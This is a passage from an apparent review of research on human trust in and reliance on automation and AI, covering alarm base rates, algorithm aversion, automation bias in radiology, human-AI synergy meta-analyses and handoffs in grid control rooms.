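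The equation includes only one earlier trial, but a fault affects trust for longer because trust in each trial depends partly on trust in the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray stopped at one trial because adding earlier ones did not improve the fit. But Raeth and Reising gave their own model of combat pilots a longer memory and a term for danger, because the human factors literature led them to expect that both would matter in combat. The original experiments, in a harmless simulated plant, could not test this.

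Participants' choice between manual and automatic control of the pumps depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. In one of them, Lee also measured participants' confidence in their ability to control the plant by hand. Trust, self-confidence and a constant bias for each individual together explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. In another experiment with different faults, the results were similar and the individual biases were linked to people's general attitudes towards automation. This link fits Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer.

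The usual summary is that operators take over from a machine when their confidence in their own skill exceeds their trust in the machine. An operator who rates her trust in an automatic pump at 7 and her own skill at 5 will tend to leave it on automatic. If a fault lowers her trust to 4, she will tend to take over, while a colleague with the same trust but a self-confidence of 3 will not. But Balfe and colleagues note that participants used unreliable automation when a fault made the plant too hard to manage by hand. To predict reliance, a designer therefore has to know how good operators think they are and whether they could do the job manually at that moment.

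### An accurate alarm that is usually wrong

Alarms can lose an operator's trust without ever malfunctioning. Suppose a detector checks a transmission line every five minutes and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 periods. The detector catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the periods without one. Over 100,000 periods, which is almost a year, the expected results are:

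| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of periods with a fault, *d* the share of faults the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

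Faults are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones, even though the system detects nearly every fault and raises a false alarm in only 1 percent of normal periods. Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

In the control room, this means about 20 false alarms and two real ones per week. There is a 39 percent chance that a new operator's first ten alarms are all false. She may well conclude that the detector is useless, even though it is right in 99 percent of periods and an alarm raises the chance of a fault about ninetyfold, from 0.1 to 9 percent. "Reliability" can therefore be misleading. Balfe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that automation less than 70 percent reliable is worse than no automation.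 This detector is far above that limit if one counts periods, but operators notice alarms, and only 9 percent of those are real.

The calculation shows what she will experience but not how she will react. If she is trained to expect ten false alarms for each real one, she might keep checking the alarms. However, in a qualitative study of test pilots using a prototype collision-avoidance system, which Balfe and colleagues also cite, the false alarm rate was one influence on the pilots' trust.

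### Losing trust and regaining it

Failures generally change trust more than successes do, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* concludes from several earlier experiments. Suppose each success adds 0.2 points to an operator's trust and each failure removes 2. One failure then cancels ten successes, so trust in a system that is right 90 percent of the time slowly falls.

An operator can have good reason for this asymmetry. Suppose a sound model makes a bad forecast on 1 percent of evenings and a model that has drifted does so on 20 percent, and the operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that hers has drifted. One good forecast should lower her estimate only to about 4 percent, while one bad forecast should raise it to about 51 percent. She learns little from a good forecast because both models usually make good ones.

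People can also lose too much trust in a machine after seeing it err. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The reasoning about drift does not justify their choice, because they had seen evidence that the alternative was worse.

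Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier result, because these participants had not first seen the algorithm make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. All of these experiments used fairly simple forecasts or estimates, so it is an open question how far they apply to a dispatcher who uses the same tool for years.

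Letting people correct a system may increase their use of it while lowering their opinion of it. In the image experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, some participants corrected the boxes that the system drew around objects, while others only marked its answers as right or wrong. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. The researchers found no loss of trust when participants adjusted which words mattered for a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. People probably notice a system's errors more when they fix definite mistakes than when they express preferences. An operator who repeatedly overrides bad forecasts is in much the same position as the participants who corrected the boxes.

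The two main ways to repair trust are to explain a failure and to correct it. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which people who learned why automation might err continued to trust and use it. Preserving trust this way is useful if the system deserves it, but harmful if the system is faulty.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both a user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and intervenes when the two are too far apart. In 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks, its rules prescribed explanations for users who trusted it too much, but corrections to its output narrowed the gap in all six observed cases. A correction can narrow the gap by raising the estimate of the system's trustworthiness, without changing the user's trust. That estimate was based on an observer's judgements, and six cases are very few, so the result is better treated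 as a reason to test corrections than as proof that they work.

### Rail signallers at work

Balfe and colleagues studied trust outside the laboratory by looking at Automatic Route Setting, a system that has run on parts of the British railway for decades. It sets the routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains get priority, but it does not show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, block it on a section of track, or set a route before it does. They rarely switch it off completely, but they often make small interventions.

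The researchers observed 21 signallers with at least five years' experience of the system, in 90-minute sessions at the same time of day. They recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds and had the signallers rate 19 statements about the system. On average, the signallers spent 48 percent of the time only monitoring and 9 percent intervening. Intervention ranged from 1 to 19 percent, and the differences between people on the same workstation were large.

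The signallers' overall trust in the system was neutral. They agreed that it worked well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, but only one chose not to use it during his session. They seem to have trusted it under certain conditions, which is more useful than trusting it equally in all conditions.

The signallers who intervened least reported more trust. They were also more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They did not rate its competence higher, although competence is the strongest influence on trust in laboratory studies. Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real safety-critical automation may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory. A simpler explanation is that experimenters vary how well the automation performs, while these signallers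 all worked with versions of one dependable system. Its competence varied too little to explain differences in their trust, but their understanding of it could vary a lot.

The study was small, with only 19 signallers in the statistical comparisons. It compared 19 statements for each of three activities, making 57 tests, and about three of these would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it may explain some. The study also does not show that understanding the system leads signallers to intervene less, because signallers who intervene less may learn more about how it behaves.

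Signallers' monitoring was unrelated to any of the trust ratings, but operators in Lee's pasteurisation plant looked more often at automation they did not trust. Signallers may watch the screen because the job requires it, whatever they think of the system. None spent three minutes or more away from his workstation.

Automatic Route Setting follows rules that a signaller can learn over the years. If experienced operators leave a system alone because they understand it, they will probably intervene more often with a learned model that they understand less, even if it performs just as well.

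### A warning budget for grid operators

In power grids, engineers have tried to make AI account for operators' limited attention. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated network and could raise an alarm when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which recovered by 1.5 units per day up to a maximum of 3. The detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would exceed this budget, because it checks the line 288 times a day and so gives almost three false alarms a day, about twice as many as the budget's recovery allows.

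The scoring also set a standard for useful warnings. If a blackout followed, an alarm counted only if the agent had raised it 10 to 60 minutes ahead, with full marks at 35 minutes. The reasoning is that a very late alarm leaves no time to study the problem, and a very early one is not specific enough. An alarm 45 minutes ahead scored 60 out of 100 if it named the right area of the network, and about 40 if it named the wrong one. A blackout without a valid warning scored −200.

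No human operator took part. The attention budget is a formula, and the competition was designed on the assumption that well-timed warnings build trust, which it did not test. Real dispatchers may not recover their attention at a steady 1.5 alarms per day, and some false alarms are much easier to dismiss than others. The competition is useful because it specifies precisely how a warning system could account for operators' limited attention, and researchers could now test that specification with dispatchers in a training simulator.

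### Telling people about a model's limits

If false expectations lead to misplaced trust, telling people about a model's weaknesses before they use it seems sensible. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 members of the British public. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, one group received very little information, and others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A further group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output.

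Examples alone, whether they showed the AI at its best or its worst, made almost no difference to how well people's trust matched its performance. Disclosing the weakness changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with the group that received little information, though not on every measure of performance. It had no reliable effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the AI once the researchers adjusted for earlier differences, such as people's general inclination to trust AI. The researchers also found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

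Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they learned in advance. Participants saw one of five sets of images, and the AI's accuracy differed between sets. The set explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between participants' case-by-case trust and the AI's actual performance, while the advance information explained only about 3 percent. But part of this difference comes from how the gap is calculated. If everyone rated the AI at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, the gap would be zero for those whose AI was right 70 percent of the time and 20 points for those whose AI was right half the time. A fairer comparison uses the trust ratings themselves, where the set of images explained 6.4 percent of the variation and the advance information a further 5.4 percent.

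Disclosure therefore has a modest effect, and experience over 15 cases may too. The participants were members of the public judging unfamiliar medical images, and they never learned which predictions were correct. A grid operator sees the real load at six o'clock every evening, so she has a much better chance of learning where her model fails. She also hears about her colleagues' experience with it.

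### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from their behaviour. Questionnaires at least concern the attitude itself, but respondents may not distinguish between the concepts in them. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The correlations among the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so the questions measured almost the same opinion.

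A general opinion can also influence answers about facts. Automatic Route Setting does not show which route it will set, but the signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that it gives explicit information about its intended actions. The wording of instructions can influence answers too. Lee and Moray told participants that they would assess the plant's predictability and dependability along with their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this may have led participants to base their trust ratings on the plant's performance, which would make the equation fit better than it should.

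Behavioural measures record how often people look at the machine, accept its output or take over from it. They don't depend on how people interpret a question, and researchers can collect them during real work. But the same behaviour can have several causes. A signaller may intervene because he distrusts the system, or because he has spotted a late train that the system has no data on. Ding and colleagues' chatbot combines behaviour with the user's own ratings, but gives about 85 percent of the weight to whether the user adopts its output, so it mostly measures reliance.

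Neither kind of measure can replace the other, and the most informative studies use both. Lee, for example, compared ratings of trust and self-confidence with the use of each controller. To test whether trust is appropriate, researchers usually vary how trustworthy the AI is and see whether people's reliance changes with it, as Benk and Sokol describe. Adding a rating of trust before each decision would help show whether a change in reliance came from a change in trust. Recording workload and the available alternatives would help identify cases in which people relied on the AI because they had no better option.

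## When relying on the AI is the right choice

An operator relies on an AI appropriately if she follows it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. How often she relies on the AI doesn't show whether she relies on it appropriately.

### Eight ways a decision can turn out

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. Suppose a grid operator has to judge 1,000 times whether a line will overload. Each time she writes down her own answer, looks at the AI's, and then decides. Alone, she would be right 800 times and the AI 900 times.

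| Her first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | She keeps an answer they share | 740 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | She drops a right answer they share (under-reliance) | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She overrules an AI error | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She gives up her right answer (over-reliance) | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | She accepts a correction | 115 |
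| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She keeps her wrong answer (under-reliance) | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | She rejects a wrong answer they share | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | She keeps a wrong answer they share (over-reliance) | 40 |

In this example, she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it, so two rows are empty. The last row counts as over-reliance because she followed a wrong answer, but she would have been wrong without the AI too. The clearest evidence of over-reliance is the 20 cases in which she gave up a right answer. Campagner and colleagues use the term differently, calling it "beneficial over-reliance" when a person accepts a correct answer from the AI in place of a wrong one.

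The table makes it easy to see when the pair does better than the AI alone. The AI is right in 740 + 0 + 115 + 45 = 900 cases. The final decision is right in 740 + 40 + 115 + 0 = 895. The 740 and the 115 appear in both sums, so they make no difference to the comparison. What remains is

pair − AI alone = (AI errors put right) − (correct AI answers spoiled) = 40 − 45 = −5

The pair therefore beats the AI alone only if the operator corrects more of the AI's answers than she spoils. Likewise, the pair beats the operator alone only if the AI leads her to fix more errors than it causes, which it does here by 115 to 20. Synergy requires the pair to beat both. This example falls short because the operator makes the AI's results slightly worse, although the AI improves hers a great deal.

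She can tell to some extent when the AI is wrong. The two disagree 220 times, and her first answer is right in 60 of these cases, or 27 percent. In the 85 cases where she keeps her answer, she is right 40 times, or 47 percent. But overruling the AI would help only if she were right more than half the time when she did it.

The operator improves on the AI's answers only if she overrules more errors than correct answers. This gets harder as the AI improves, as it does for a person who checks a machine's switching decisions. Here the AI gives nine correct answers for every error, so she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule an error as a correct answer. She is only eight times as likely, because she overrules 40 percent of the errors and 5 percent of the correct answers.

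A person can also rely on an AI well in most cases and still fail to improve on it. Campagner and colleagues propose a test of appropriate reliance over a whole set of cases. The person should accept the AI's answer more often than not when only the AI is right, and keep their own more often than not when only they are right. The operator passes both parts, by 115 cases to 45 and by 40 to 20. The pair still does worse than the AI alone, because the operator wrongly overrides the AI in 45 cases and rightly overrides it in only 40.

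### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used a real AI, and the other five used a simulated one. The last two columns below are sums of the published pattern counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | AI errors put right | Correct AI answers spoiled |
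|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Only the last three studies show synergy. In all three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI alone, though only slightly for the spinal X-rays. The spinal X-ray study also had the largest gain, nine points, but it used only 12 images. In the other four studies, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians' final decisions were less accurate than the AI's answers.

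Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", arguing that a strong AI can prevent synergy by making people less ready to correct it. The counts support only part of this explanation. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer only 9 to 15 percent of the time, while those who were wrong when the AI was right kept theirs 59 to 84 percent of the time. Their main problem was relying on the AI too little, and they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

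A simpler explanation is that when an AI is more accurate, people have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly override. The trap may still exist where people work with one system for years and gradually stop checking it. These studies did not examine that situation.

The ulcerative colitis study shows that synergy is possible without appropriate reliance as Campagner and colleagues define it. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer 174 times and rejected it 345 times. But they also kept 494 correct answers when the AI was wrong, which more than made up for the corrections they rejected.

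### Results across hundreds of experiments

Seven studies are too few to show how common synergy is. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots. An effect size expresses a difference between two conditions on a common scale. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

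People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a *g* of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). On a scale where one standard deviation is 10 points, adding AI raised people's scores by about 5 points, but the combination scored 3.5 points below the better of the two.

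The improvement over people working alone was large when the AI alone outperformed the person, but not when the person outperformed the AI. Much of the improvement may therefore come from people adopting answers from an AI that performs better than they do. Distinguishing this from synergy requires testing the AI alone, and more than nine-tenths of the effect sizes do not allow such a test.

The forerunner of this analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with other kinds of AI. Its results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).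 The seven clinical studies showed the same division.

In one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

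The 2026 analysis also found better results on both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the labour, for example by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. They examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with divided labour may also differ from the others in other ways.

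They state other limits too. They included only peer-reviewed work in English, and smaller experiments reported larger improvements over people alone, which may be a sign of selective publication. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical of the rest. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. The negative result held when they removed eight outlying experiments, but it shrank to −0.20.

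The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because the standard is whichever of the two scored higher alone in the experiment, and chance can raise that score. An organisation may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better, and the law may require a person to decide in any case. The two analyses therefore don't show that people should stop working with AI, but they do show that when the pair does better than the person alone, this is no evidence that it does better than the AI alone.

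### Automation bias and complacency

Operators over-rely on machines partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Complacency, a drop in vigilance over a machine that usually works, mostly leads to errors of omission.

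*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes an early experiment in which cancer specialists read mammograms with a computer's help. When the computer failed to detect an abnormality, a significant number of them took no action. With ambiguous images, they treated the absence of a prompt as reassurance. A grid operator makes the same kind of error if she assumes a line is safe because no alarm has sounded.

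Errors of commission can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

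| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The fall in accuracy exaggerates the harm, though, because the figures near 80 percent in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* are for readings with correct advice. Radiologists with no advice might have scored lower, so part of the fall could be the loss of useful help. It is also unclear how the result applies to a tool that is wrong once in a thousand cases. Its errors would do less damage in total, but radiologists would have less reason to watch for them.

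Similar errors occur outside mammography. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks and a lack of time all make automation bias more likely, and organisations can reduce it but not reliably remove it.

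A more recent experiment gives weaker evidence of over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested members of the public on questions where an AI model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for people without help and 37.7 percent for the model.

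The model's help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the averages do not show participants giving up right answers for wrong ones, since their accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong. Better evidence of over-reliance is that participants favoured the model's first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

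### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Experts can also give an AI's advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI was a 2019 model, so the experiment is more informative about how experts use advice than about what AI can do now.

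The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent. The AI's predictions did not help on average because they raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. They raised it when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. They also raised it for radiologists who were unsure and lowered it for those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

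To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In terms of odds, it is

final odds = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the information the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

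Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of fluid in the lung at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4, but the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, so its prediction should multiply her odds by only 1.5, giving 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. If she treats it as independent evidence, she reaches 12 to 1, or 92 percent. If she also gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by 2 and reaches 6 to 1, or 86 percent. Underweighting the prediction partly offsets the double counting, but she is still too confident.

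Giving the AI too little weight cannot do harm by itself, because the radiologist's estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading can make her decisions worse. If she has already examined a faint shadow and dismissed it, an uncertain prediction based on that shadow should hardly change her estimate, but she may take it as new evidence and change a correct decision. This would explain why the AI did harm when it was uncertain and the radiologist was not.

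Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. The results also show why urging experts to trust an AI more, or less, is unlikely to be enough, since the outcome depends on which cases they follow it in. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions too readily, while those in Agarwal's gave accurate predictions too little weight.

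### Explanations and confidence displays

A common proposal is to show operators why the AI gave its answer, so that they can spot bad reasoning. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how people and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, but the researchers reported no such association for synergy. An explanation can also be persuasive when the answer is wrong, and Campagner and colleagues cite a growing literature on the risk that explanations make people defer more to the AI.

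Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave participants such feedback. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback (*g* = −0.31), and better when they had both (*g* = 0.30).

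The result makes sense, because a person needs to know which answers were wrong to learn what a suspicious explanation looks like. But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95 percent interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so Berger and colleagues rightly call for experiments that do. If feedback does make explanations more useful, they should help a grid operator, who sees the real load the same evening, more than a radiologist, who may never learn how a patient fared.

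Showing operators how confident the AI is in each answer helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. An AI that reports 90 percent confidence in all 1,000 of its answers and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the operator find the 100 wrong answers. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. On questions about deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

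Xu and colleagues also used confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's. This raised accuracy from 68.9 percent for the model alone to 69.3 percent, a difference far too small for their study to confirm. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The participants were not experts, and an expert's answers might have added more. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

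### Deciding first and splitting the task

An operator who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's cannot simply copy it. Campagner and colleagues recommend this to slow people down and make them think. But all the counts from their seven studies come from clinicians who decided first, and four of the studies showed no synergy. We can't tell from these figures whether deciding first helped, because there are no counts from clinicians who saw the AI's answer from the start.

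Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may protect people from bad advice but also make them hold on to their own mistakes. Across the seven studies, clinicians who were right switched to the AI's wrong answer between 9 and 36 percent of the time. This seems low compared with the mammogram experiment, in which most radiologists' ratings were wrong after a wrong suggestion. But in five of the seven studies, clinicians who were wrong kept their answer more often than they accepted the AI's correct one. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

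Checking the AI's forecasts by making the same forecasts by hand takes time. An operator who used to make 12 forecasts per shift would still have to make all 12, and the AI would save her no time. This check is therefore best suited to decisions that come up rarely or in which an error would have serious consequences.

Splitting the task keeps the operator and the AI from doing the same work. One way to split it is by case. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-case example is weak on very hot evenings, which make up 150 of the cases. It gets 90 of these right, and the operator gets 120. On the other 850, the AI gets 810 right. If she decides the 150 cases alone and the AI decides the rest, they get 930 right, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 895 when she reviews everything. The gain depends on identifying the difficult cases in advance. A thermometer is enough to identify them here, but the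 AI's own confidence may not be.

The other way is to divide each case into steps. Xu and colleagues had the model break questions into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. Among the questions the model was least confident about, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for those about long texts and by 10 for factual ones that required a search. It made no difference on questions about deception, and accuracy fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures come from small groups of questions, since the whole test covered only 122.

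The failure on deception occurred in a task where participants had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out the suspicious behaviour. Dividing a task into steps can therefore omit the question that the person needs to answer. For example, a grid operator who only checks whether each forecast is plausible may never consider whether two lines could fail together.

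### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

Designers often aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. Even in a well-defined task, calibrated trust is not enough for synergy. Suppose an operator knows that the AI is right 90 percent of the time and that she is right 80 percent of the time. If she knows nothing else, her best policy is to follow the AI every time, which makes the pair right 90 percent of the time, the same as the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy cannot in general produce synergy. To do better than the AI alone, the operator needs to know something about the individual case.

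Benk and Sokol, who think the question of trust suits only well-defined problems, make a more fundamental objection. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees to shelter him, and he slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool was well placed, since it was right about the distance, but the distance was not what mattered most. Their argument is roughly this:

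1. Trust can be calibrated only against a fixed standard of what a correct output is.
2. In an ill-defined decision, people do not fully know their options, their aims or the possible consequences, and the AI may change what they want.
3. Such a decision therefore has no fixed standard, and calibrating trust in the AI does not address what makes it difficult.

They want designers to also use AI to help people work out what they want, which options they have and how to choose between them. An operator deciding whether to use her last spare line would then get help comparing the overload with the risk of having no reserve, as well as a recommendation she can accept or reject.

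Benk and Sokol consider the objection that calibrated trust only needs a more exact definition. Guo and colleagues, for example, use statistical decision theory to define good reliance, comparing people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only when someone has already settled the possible outcomes and the value of each, which is the difficult part of an ill-defined decision. They also admit that their own proposal would judge a decision by how well the person made it, yet few people would call the hiker's choice a success after his injury.

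A better reply is that most ill-defined decisions contain well-defined questions. The hiker still needs to know which path is shorter, and an operator deciding how much reserve to keep still needs to know tonight's load. If she trusts a bad forecast, she can think carefully about her aims and still overload the system. A control room can also make part of a decision well-defined in advance, for example with a rule that one spare line must stay in reserve during storms. An operator can then check whether a proposed switching action follows the rule. The managers who choose the rule still have to decide how much that reserve is worth, and they can't learn that from the AI's record of accurate forecasts.

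## The handoff from machine to human

Even an operator who relies on an AI in the right cases has to take over when it can no longer do the task. A handoff is a transfer of a task or of control between machine and human, in either direction, during operation. Handing a task to the machine is usually easier because the operator can choose a calm moment. Handoffs to the human differ in who starts them and how much the human knows at that point.

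| Kind of handoff | Example in the grid control room | What the operator knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The AI stops switching at ten every Sunday night for maintenance | The time and the reason |
| Requested by the machine | The AI reports that two meters disagree and asks her to take over | That something is wrong, and perhaps what |
| Begun by the human | She sees a storm coming and turns off automatic switching | Her own reason |
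| Silent | A meter freezes at 340 megawatts and the AI goes on switching as if the load were steady | Nothing |

A machine's request for the operator to take over may come ten minutes ahead or with no notice. Operators may also take control on their own initiative, for reasons unrelated to any fault. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

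In a silent handoff, the machine can no longer handle the task and nobody knows that a person needs to take over. Automation can cause this by working well, because it may "camouflage" a fault, as Bainbridge put it, by correcting for its effects. Suppose the load on a power line with a 400-megawatt limit would grow by 10 megawatts every ten minutes, but an AI holds it at 380 by diverting the growth to a neighbouring line with 60 megawatts of room. The operator sees a steady 380 for an hour. Then the neighbouring line is full, the load starts to rise, and she has 20 minutes before it reaches the limit. Without the AI, she would also have had 20 minutes, but the neighbouring line would still have had 60 megawatts of room.

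Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual changes in whatever they control. A gradual decline in performance under difficult conditions is often an advantage in people, but it makes a machine's failure harder to notice. Failure is similarly hard to notice in a learned model that returns plausible forecasts in unfamiliar conditions.

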